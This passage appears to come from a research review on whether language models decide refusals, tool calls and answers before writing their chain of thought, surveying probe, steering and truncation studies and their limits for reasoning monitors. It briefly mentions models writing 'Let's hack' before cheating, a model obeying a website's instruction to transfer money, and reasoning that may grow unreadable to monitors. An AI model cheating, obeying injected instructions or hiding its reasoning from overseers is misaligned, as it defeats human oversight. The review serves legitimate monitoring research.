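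If the model always took the same action in a given situation, differences between situations would explain all the variation in outcomes. For Qwen3-8B, they explained 91% of it without reasoning but only 62% with reasoning, so a good deal more depended on what the model wrote next. On a set of banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of the remaining variation, and the first 70% determined about three fifths. Early in the reasoning, probes on hidden states predicted the outcome no better than a simple text classifier.

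The pattern varied between models. Even without reasoning, the situation explained only about half of the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a quarter for the small model SmolLM3-3B. If an outcome is still open after the prompt, chance in sampling can decide it rather than deliberation by the model.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model pick one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

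The written text strongly influenced these choices. When Okcu and colleagues put reasoning from a different position into the prompt, the model mostly favoured the move that went with that reasoning. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second-choice direction always switched its preference when its confidence was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time even when its confidence was at least 0.95.

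In this task, steering changed the model's move far less reliably than changing what it had written. Okcu and colleagues could read from the last few reasoning tokens how firmly the model had settled on a move, but adding a vector there produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. They tested only a few kinds of steering, so others might work.

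## Answers to easy and hard questions

It is hard to say how much thought a refusal or a tool call needs. When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how much reasoning helps by comparing a model's accuracy with and without it written out. If the model does equally well either way, it can probably find the answer while it processes the prompt. If written reasoning makes it much more accurate, many of its final answers were probably not available before it began writing.

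The reason is that a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that the pass that produces the answer after the reasoning can't do any of the multi-step work. On synthetic logic puzzles, Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 98.7% of the time with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer no more often than chance.

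### Four yes-or-no tasks

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for early answers in five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. None is a reasoning model. They reason here because the prompt contains four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:".

All four tasks use yes-or-no questions. In Anachronisms, the model judges whether a sentence contains something from the wrong time period, such as a soldier speaking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action is appropriate, and in Sports Understanding, whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In Logical Deduction, it reads a description of the order of three objects and judges whether a statement about them is true.

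Cox and colleagues read the hidden state at the final colon of the prompt. They subtract the average state before a "no" from the average state before a "yes", and score each new question by the cosine similarity between its state and that difference. They also shuffle which answer gets the letter A, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the five models, and the range of their probes' scores:

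| Task | Change in accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports Understanding | +9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | +9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes are nearly perfect on tasks where reasoning adds almost nothing to accuracy. They are weakest on Logical Deduction, where reasoning raises Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models mostly work out those answers while they write.

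The relation is weaker than the averages suggest. Reasoning helps about as much on the sports questions as on the logic questions, but the sports answers are much easier to predict. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning, yet its answers are also the easiest to predict before it reasons. Gemma 2 2B's answers are the hardest to predict, although reasoning doesn't help it at all. It gets about 62% of these questions right with or without reasoning, so many of its answers are probably close to guesses, which no probe could predict. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the reasoning determines the answer or that the model is close to guessing.

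### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's changed.

On Logical Deduction, this result fits poorly with the probe results. Qwen 2.5 3B gave the same answer with and without its reasoning in all 50 cases, yet its probe had an AUROC of only 0.690. The model may have worked out the answer after the ellipsis, as in the truncation tests, or the state at the colon may have contained the answer in a form that a simple probe couldn't detect. A low AUROC is therefore not good evidence that the model needed to write out its reasoning.

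In another test, GPT-5 made minimal edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On Anachronisms, this changed 52–78% of the answers, even though the early answers were almost perfectly readable and the models hardly needed their reasoning. On Social Chemistry, where the early answers were just as readable, it changed only 10–38%. A model can evidently have an answer before it writes and still change it in response to a bad argument, so these early answers are not early decisions in the strict sense.

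Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted reasoning across a wider range of difficulty. Like Lanham and colleagues, they put a mistake into one step of a correct chain of thought and let the model continue from there. They tested three models, and the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
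| MMLU (general knowledge exams) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Differences in the kinds of error between the datasets do not explain the trend. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on the word problems and 64.5% on a set of long arithmetic expressions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Human annotators judged some BIG-Bench Hard responses correct that Jia and Mu had labeled as errors. In a random sample, the annotators found an error rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. That was still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on GSM8K.

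These results seem to contradict the test on Anachronisms, where models readily followed bad reasoning on questions they found easy. However, Cox and colleagues supply a complete argument for the wrong answer, while Jia and Mu alter one step, so the model can still return to the correct working.

A model may also follow a wrong step because it doesn't know the step is wrong, rather than because the task takes many steps. Among the MMLU subjects, the error rate was lowest for high-school psychology (7.5%) and highest for "global facts" (53.7%). Recalling a statistic about the world doesn't take a long calculation, but a model that doesn't know the statistic has little reason to reject a false one in its own reasoning.

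DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model in the study, followed the errors much less often, in 2.7–16.8% of continuations depending on the dataset. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training. But they altered steps after its main reasoning block, when it may already have worked out the answer, so the comparison with the other two models is not quite fair.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

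To test whether the early signal influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added or subtracted the yes-minus-no difference from the hidden states. They did this only on questions the model had answered correctly, and always pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

For every model and task, the probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors disturbed these larger models less. In the smaller models, the random vectors also changed many answers, levelling off at about half. A model too disrupted to reason would change half its answers by guessing.

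Cox and colleagues then had the language model GPT-5-mini check each steered response for false premises and for a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. Some responses supported the wrong answer with invented facts. On one question about whether a sports sentence was plausible, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly, but the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so judged the sentence plausible. Other responses stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

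These two failures suggest different routes to the answer. An invented premise can lead to the wrong conclusion through the text, but the limes answer can't have come from the argument before it. Cox and colleagues take the second kind of failure as evidence that the steered signal can bypass the written reasoning. They acknowledge a simpler explanation. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those where the model states its answer, so the vector could have changed the final word directly.

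Many of the responses were also incoherent. In a random sample of 200, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as having false premises with a conclusion that followed, 40 as having true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both flaws. It labeled the remaining five sound, which must be a mistake, since all the final answers were wrong. The share with both flaws grew as the steering got stronger. The coherent cases are hard to explain as damage to the model alone, but damage probably accounts for much of the rest.

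It is also unclear what the direction represents. Cox and colleagues found that it makes words for general concepts more likely, such as "impossible" on Anachronisms, rather than answer labels. They suggest that the model computes a judgement about the sentence, from which the answer follows. There is similar uncertainty about refusal, where a probe may be detecting how harmful a request seems.

Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probes did considerably worse than in the chat models except on Anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Even on Anachronisms, steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble steering this model's moves in a grid. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written text, but results from one model and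 one steering method aren't enough to establish that.

### Tracking the answer through the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

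They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to recover the model's eventual answer from what came before, in three ways. Forced answering is the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and names the option the model seems to be heading for, or declines if the text gives no clear sign. An attention probe reads the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$ at one layer for all the tokens so far and combines them into a weighted average,

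$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_j}},$$

where training sets the vector $\mathbf{q}$ and so determines which tokens count most. It then predicts the answer from the average.

Averaging over tokens made a large difference. On R1's MMLU-Redux responses, the attention probe identified the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over positions, while a linear probe on a single token did so 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reliance on single tokens may also partly explain the mid-reasoning dips in the refusal and tool-call signals.

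On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer it already has. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, which suggests that the model was finding the answer as it wrote.

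They measure the contrast by comparing how quickly the methods improve. They plot accuracy against the share of the reasoning completed, fit a smooth curve, and take its average slope, $\Delta$, over steps of 5%. The performativity score is

$$\lvert \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \rvert.$$

If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the whole chain and the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, and the score is their difference, 0.55. A score near 0 means that the monitor's accuracy grows about as fast as the probe's.

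| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's scores differ very sharply between the two sets of questions. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux, and the probes transferred less well to GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS-120B, which may have distorted its probe score. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives much the same results.

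The score does not reflect a constant gap between the monitor and the probe. If the monitor stayed 30 points behind throughout, the two slopes would be equal and the score would be 0, even though the text would omit a good deal. The monitor also has no text to judge before the reasoning starts, and it has instructions to decline when in doubt, so it would trail the probe somewhat early on even if the model stated its answer as soon as it reasonably could.

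Probes tended to detect the answer earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues applied the same probes to four smaller models distilled from R1. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. Probe results were fairly similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and much better for the full R1. A larger model can probably answer more questions without working through them, so the same question is easier for it. Distillation may also account for part of the difference.

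### What backtracking indicates

If a model already has its answer, phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark corrections, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the reasoning. They then separated out the responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, which made up 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux.

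Turns occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, such turns occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts. These rates support the weaker claim that turns are about twice as common when the model is unsure.

Two of R1's responses show the difference. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. The other question was what a `print` statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence reaching 90%. At the 38th step, R1 pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

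The timing was less consistent across the full set. In R1's MMLU-Redux responses, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a different order of events. The results also changed considerably with the size of the window. A monitor could treat backtracking as a sign that the model was uncertain about the question, but not as a reliable marker of when its internal answer changed.

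### Stopping early

If the answer is ready early, a developer can save computation by stopping the model there. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.

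The saving on GPQA-Diamond is consistent with the surplus that Scalena and colleagues found in chains where reasoning was needed. In those chains, the point where the answer settled depended mainly on the model's family rather than on question difficulty. This is compatible with difficulty strongly affecting whether a model has the answer at the start, because that point also reflects how long the model tends to continue once it has the answer.

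Difficulty still mattered somewhat in the chains that Scalena and colleagues kept. In some of GPT-OSS-20B's chains on one set of mathematics problems, the model became confident in a wrong or provisional answer before it reached its final one. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went directly to the final answer.

### Forecasts that reasoning barely improves

Hard questions do not always make the written reasoning more important. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studied models trained to forecast news events. A typical prompt contains several news articles and a question, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model reasons, then gives a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The smaller model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was right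 only about 37% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter version's usual answers with the answers it gave when they supplied an empty reasoning block. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two further sets. The answers are free text, so chance can't explain much of that agreement. The stated probabilities were also nearly the same with and without reasoning. On the main set, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

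To see where reasoning helped, the researchers divided the questions into thirds by how much the model's immediate answers varied. Where the answers mostly agreed, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. In the middle third it rose from 35% to 39%, and where the answers varied most, from 9% to 13%. The articles for that last group rarely contained the right answer, so the model mostly lacked information, which more reasoning couldn't supply.

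A classifier that used this spread to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30–47% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about one point. The forecasts are a counterexample to a simple link between difficulty and early answers. Early answers seem to depend on how much the model can gain by working through the question in writing, and it gains little when the answer is obvious or the necessary facts are missing.

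### What the probes know about a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the 8B model, but to predict whether its forecast would prove correct rather than what it would be. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, these probes had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe they finally chose uses hidden states from late in the reasoning and scored about the same.

This is some evidence that the model's chance of answering correctly is largely set by then, but the model may not have chosen an answer yet. The 8B model was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer and on 26–33% when they didn't. A probe could predict this fairly well just by detecting whether the articles contain a likely answer.

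The probe's main advantage over the model's stated probability is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Sarfati and colleagues sort $N$ forecasts into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share that were correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. When the model stated a probability of about 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time, so that bin has a gap of 0.31. Over all bins, the error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. The probe ranked forecasts no better than the stated probabilities did, so it corrects the model's overconfidence without being better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

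The probe also did better for two other language models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, whose stated probabilities had more than twice the probe's error. But on mathematics problems, a model trained specifically to state accurate confidence did slightly better than the probe after the researchers adjusted its stated values.

### Removing the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt to test whether the reasoning reveals what drives a forecast. They ran the 8B model three times with each version and compared the average stated probability and the wording of the reasoning. If an article matters, removing it should change both.

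The change in probability after removing an article was only weakly related to the change in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. Removing an article moved the probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary runs of the same prompt, so a person reading it would have had little indication that the article mattered.

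Some of these cases may be noise, since an average over three runs is not very stable and a shift of 0.05 is small. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.065, chance alone would push roughly 35% of cases over the threshold, which is the share that crossed it. The measure of the reasoning is also crude. It compares words and sequences of characters, so a trace could lose the one sentence that mattered and still count as unchanged.

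The correctness probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases. This partly supports a real effect, but random differences between runs could also move the two together.

The reasoning acknowledged false evidence much more often when the researchers inserted one misleading article into each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the 23% from the removal test, because the two rates have different denominators. An inserted article is also easier to notice in the reasoning, since the model can cite it by name, whereas reasoning written without an article can't mention that the article is missing.

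## Whether a readable signal is a decision

A probe learns to predict an outcome from anything in the hidden state that correlates with it, which could be a decision, the topic of the request, or the next word. Han and colleagues argue that researchers who treat a successful answer probe as evidence of a decision overlook the last possibility in particular.

When a model weighs several options in writing, its hidden state just before it names each one must contain the information needed to write that name. Suppose a puzzle asks which of five people has a key, and the model is about to write "Ben can't have it". A probe would detect Ben in the hidden state, even though the model is about to rule him out. If the model were about to name the right person, the probe would detect that person, and a researcher who compared the probe's output only with the final answer might conclude that the model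 had already decided.

The timing of the signal in Qwen3.5-4B fits this explanation. On synthetic logic puzzles, a probe read the model's state before and after the final answer first appeared in the model's conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared, the probe identified it 18% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

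### Two targets at the same position

To separate the two explanations, Han and colleagues train two probes of the same design on the same hidden states. One predicts which option the model will name next, and the other predicts its final answer. They use only solutions that end in the right answer but name a wrong option before the right one, and they take the hidden state from just before the first wrong option. The two targets therefore always differ. The puzzles present all the options in the same role and in random order, so surface features don't reveal the answer.

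The two probes need different baselines. In a puzzle with $K$ options, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next name is always a wrong option at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract the average baseline from each probe's accuracy and call the difference between the two results the emission gap. For Qwen3.5-4B, on 353 puzzles, the gap is

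$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 \approx 0.70.$$

The probe therefore nearly always predicted the upcoming name correctly, but its accuracy on the final answer was barely above chance. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, with accuracies of 86.7% on the name and 24.0% on the final answer, and a gap of 0.575.

The gap was large at every layer tested from the 20th of 32 onwards, not just at the last, where a gap might not be surprising because that layer has to favour the next word.

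A probe might also be too weak to detect the final answer. To check, Han and colleagues added a vector representing the right answer to the hidden states and trained the probe again. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without the vector. The probe can evidently detect a faint signal of this kind, but the model might represent the answer in another form that the probe can't read.

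In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's state just before one name with its state from just before another name in the same solution. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. They note that this is close to what they would expect, since the state has to supply the next word. But changing what the model was about to write had little visible effect on its conclusion, at least in these puzzles. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

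### When the final answer is easier to read

Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result on MMLU, a set of general knowledge exams. Han and colleagues turned on the model's reasoning and used attention probes like Boppana and colleagues', which combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far. They used one probe to predict the next option letter the model would mention within 64 tokens, and another to predict the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. They tested both probes on 467 questions, at every position in the reasoning where the next letter differed from the final answer, and compared each probe with a rule that always guesses the most common letter.

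At layer 22, the next-letter probe beat its baseline by 23.0 percentage points and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives −39.8 points, whereas the same subtraction gave a positive number for the puzzles. At layer 31, the margins were 17.3 and 57.6 points.

The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the next letter is a harder target: it keeps changing, while the final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought. But the final-answer probe was clearly detecting more than the next word. It already beat its baseline by 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option letter, whereas a rule that repeats the last letter mentioned gains only 17.5 points overall. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time,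 so it was tracking the model's own answer and not just the content of the question.

Before this experiment, Han and colleagues tried to follow Boppana and colleagues' setup with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, little better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. The attempt did not reproduce the early readability found in larger models, but its probe was weaker because it used only a 64-token window.

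Just before this model first mentioned an option other than its final answer, the probes identified the letter it was about to mention 79.4% of the time and its final answer 30.3% of the time, much as in the puzzles. But a control failed, because a next-letter probe trained on shuffled labels was right 42.6% of the time when it should have been right about a third of the time. This probably happened because models tend to discuss the options in order. Han and colleagues therefore excluded this result from their main claim.

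Han and colleagues decline to generalise from either the puzzles or the exam questions. The two experiments differ in model, task, reading positions and type of probe, and any of these could have reversed the order. The team tried to run both models on both tasks but did not complete the comparison, because the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles under the new setup. They treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the information was missing. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was also easier to read than its next letter, at the one layer where the result was usable. Since the same model can show either order, the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

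### The next word before any reasoning

Han and colleagues ran their main tests partway through the text. When a probe reads the model's state before any reasoning, the next word is usually a neutral opening such as "Okay", which Ri and colleagues found gives little information about the outcome.

The next-word explanation fits better when refusals open with a stock phrase. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a refusal probe on Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly all begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The ten tokens that score highest along the probe's direction are all versions of "as", so the probe mostly detects how the reply will open. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces 17 refusals through a model's layers and finds that "sorry" is the top prediction by layer 23 in all of them. The paper cautions that this does not locate a point where the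 model decides to refuse.

Controlling for the first word may not be enough. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity theft example, the distilled Llama model had several ways to begin its reasoning, all starting with "Okay, so". It refused every time it went on to say that someone was asking it how to commit the crime, and nearly always complied when it said that it was trying to figure out how someone might do it. A hidden state that makes one of these openings more likely would help a probe predict the outcome, but a classifier that sees only "Okay" would not have that information. The probe would then be detecting a tendency toward one opening, and the outcome would still depend on which opening the model happened to write.

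### Topic and harmfulness

A probe trained on thousands of different prompts can also succeed by sorting them into kinds. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that probes could identify which of five tasks a prompt belonged to from the vectors for the input words, before the model had done much computation. Translation prompts, for instance, begin with a recognisable instruction to translate. If a model refused translation requests more often than others, a probe could predict many refusals from that instruction alone.

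Steering vectors can pick up the topic in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares its probe's direction with the plain difference between two average states, and finds that the difference also contains information about the topic and how current the subject matter is. Esakkiraja et al. and Cox et al. both build their steering vectors from such differences.

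Ri and colleagues report separate scores for harmful and benign prompts, but this addresses only part of the problem, since requests within each group still differ in subject and in how dangerous they look. The first-word classifier can't control for these differences because its input doesn't include the request.

The obvious remedy is a classifier that reads the whole prompt and predicts what the model will do. Mendi and Bent included one in their study of when a model chooses to speak, and it accounted for most of the early signal. A similar classifier for refusals or tool calls might account for much less. Even if it accounted for all of the signal, the model might still have decided early, since a text classifier can predict a decision that follows directly from the prompt. But the probe would provide no additional evidence of an early decision.

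A text baseline is less useful for questions with a right answer, because another capable model can answer them. The questions the model gets wrong are more informative, because a probe that predicts the model's particular mistakes, as Han and colleagues' probe did on MMLU, must be using something about the model itself.

### Outcomes the model still has to work out

Even if a probe predicts the result perfectly, the model may still need its reasoning to reach that result each time. A probe could also predict part of the result before the model has found the rest. For example, whether the product of two long numbers is odd depends only on their last digits, so a probe might predict this from the prompt while the model still has to do the multiplication in writing.

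This objection applies especially to refusals and tool calls because they have only two outcomes. A single feature of the prompt, such as how dangerous it looks, may be enough to predict the outcome well, even if the model goes through its policy in writing every time and could in principle reach the other conclusion.

Reasoning can also shift choices systematically. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that turning thinking on nearly eliminated unnecessary tool calls but increased the number of missed ones, regardless of the system prompt's style. A probe trained on choices made after thinking could learn this pattern and predict those choices well, even though the thinking had helped produce them. However, turning thinking on may change the model's state before it writes anything, so the result does not show that the written reasoning caused the shift.

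Cox and colleagues allow for something between a prediction and a settled decision. They describe the early answers in their experiments as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", because a misleading argument could often overturn them. This matters for a monitor because the written reasoning can still influence such answers.

A strong signal can even reverse without outside interference. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* describes a late drop in refusal, though Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3 showed little or none of it. How well an early reading predicts the final outcome may therefore depend on the model's training.

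### Steering that continues into the reasoning

Steering is meant to show that a signal affects the outcome rather than merely accompanying it. Esakkiraja and colleagues extract their tool-call vector from states before any reasoning, to capture the model's initial inclination before the written text can influence it. Their control with an unrelated vector is good evidence that the direction is related to tool calls. But they keep adding the vector while the model reasons, so it could act during the reasoning even though it was extracted beforehand.

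Cox and colleagues start steering only after the last token of the prompt, so the steering never alters the state that their probe reads. Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, they use unrelated vectors as a control. They also respond to two objections.

One objection is that strong steering simply damages the model's ability to reason. Cox and colleagues reply that a damaged model would be unlikely to invent premises that fit the later conclusion so well. The other objection is that steering changes the written argument, which then changes the answer. They reply that some responses state true premises and then reach a conclusion that contradicts them.

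Each reply is reasonable, but they rely on different sets of the model's responses. The invented premises are what one would expect if the steering changed the answer through the written reasoning, while the contradictory conclusions could come from steering the final words directly. Cox and colleagues suggest switching the vector off before the model states its answer, but leave that test to future work. They claim to have found a direction, available before the reasoning, that influences the answer, and they remain agnostic about whether their steering alters an early commitment. The labels behind these replies are also a little unstable. When GPT-5-mini classified 200 of the responses a second time, 81.5% received the same label.

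Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering can work through the text. They had a distilled DeepSeek model rewrite its reasoning while they steered it away from refusing. When they removed the steering but kept the new reasoning, about half of the effect remained.

Researchers can limit where steering acts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which steers models towards emotions such as fear while they make risky choices, compares steering only during the reasoning with steering that continues into the final response. To test for early decisions, researchers would need to change only the state at the end of the prompt. Gong and colleagues did this and reliably switched tool calls on and off in simple requests, but only with thinking turned off.

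### Evidence for an early decision

A convincing case for an early decision would need several results for the same model on the same prompts. A probe should predict the outcome of new prompts better than a classifier that reads only their text, since otherwise the probe may just be detecting the topic. The outcome should also stay the same when researchers regenerate the full reasoning many times from the prompt alone. If it varies, something the model wrote must have made the difference.

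Finally, changing only the early state should change the outcome after the model has reasoned as usual. This test would distinguish a decision from a result that the model still has to work out. In the multiplication example, altering the signal for "odd" would not change the product if the model then calculated it from the numbers in the prompt.

Such an intervention needs its own checks. Unrelated vectors of the same size should have little effect, and the method should work where an effect is almost certain. Han and colleagues ran the second check by steering the state just before the model wrote its answer, but none of 400 answers changed. They therefore drew no conclusion from their steering experiment. Without the check, they might have taken a faulty method's lack of effect as evidence that the states had no influence.

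The table shows how much of this evidence the main studies supply:

| Study | Outcome | Prediction beyond the prompt's text | Stability when the whole reasoning is rerun | Intervention on the early state alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Refusal | Partly: text control sees only the first reasoning word | Partly: consistency measured from 20% onwards | No |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Refusal | No | Yes: outcomes vary on some prompts | No: removed a direction throughout the run |
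| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Tool call | Partly: new prompts, but no text baseline | No | No: steered the reasoning too |
| Gong and colleagues | Tool call | No: one verb already predicts the call | No: the model wrote no reasoning | Yes, but with thinking off |
| Cox and colleagues | Answer | Partly: new questions, but no text baseline | No: removed or replaced the reasoning | No: steered only after the prompt |
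| Boppana and colleagues | Answer | Partly: text monitor reads the reasoning but may decline to answer | No | No |

No study in the table supplies all of the evidence, partly because thorough resampling can take a prohibitive amount of compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, as Boppana and colleagues note. Smaller models don't have this problem. Ri and colleagues already have 32 complete responses per prompt with thinking turned on, so they could directly measure how often the outcome was stable by counting the prompts on which all 32 agreed.

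Qwen3-8B would be a good model for a combined test, because Ri et al., Yamaguchi et al. and Gong et al. all used it. Researchers could rerun its reasoning to find requests that it always refuses or always answers, and check whether a probe predicts these outcomes better than a text classifier. They could then alter the state at the last token of the prompt, leave thinking on, and see whether the outcome stays the same.

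## What a monitor can still learn from reasoning written after the decision

Even if such a test showed that Qwen3-8B had decided to refuse before writing anything, a monitor could still use the reasoning to predict the refusal. The other information a monitor can expect to find there depends partly on whether the model needs to write things down or only tends to.

### What a model has to write

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on two possibilities, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity means that a model can't complete a task with enough sequential steps in a single forward pass, so it has to use the text as working memory, and by default people can understand that text. Propensity means that a model may write out its thoughts even when it doesn't need to. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating, or explained that they were transferring money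 because a website told them to.

It is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning (necessity) and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to (propensity). The difference matters because a model can lose the tendency more easily than the need, for instance if developers penalise long reasoning or the model becomes aware that someone is reading it.

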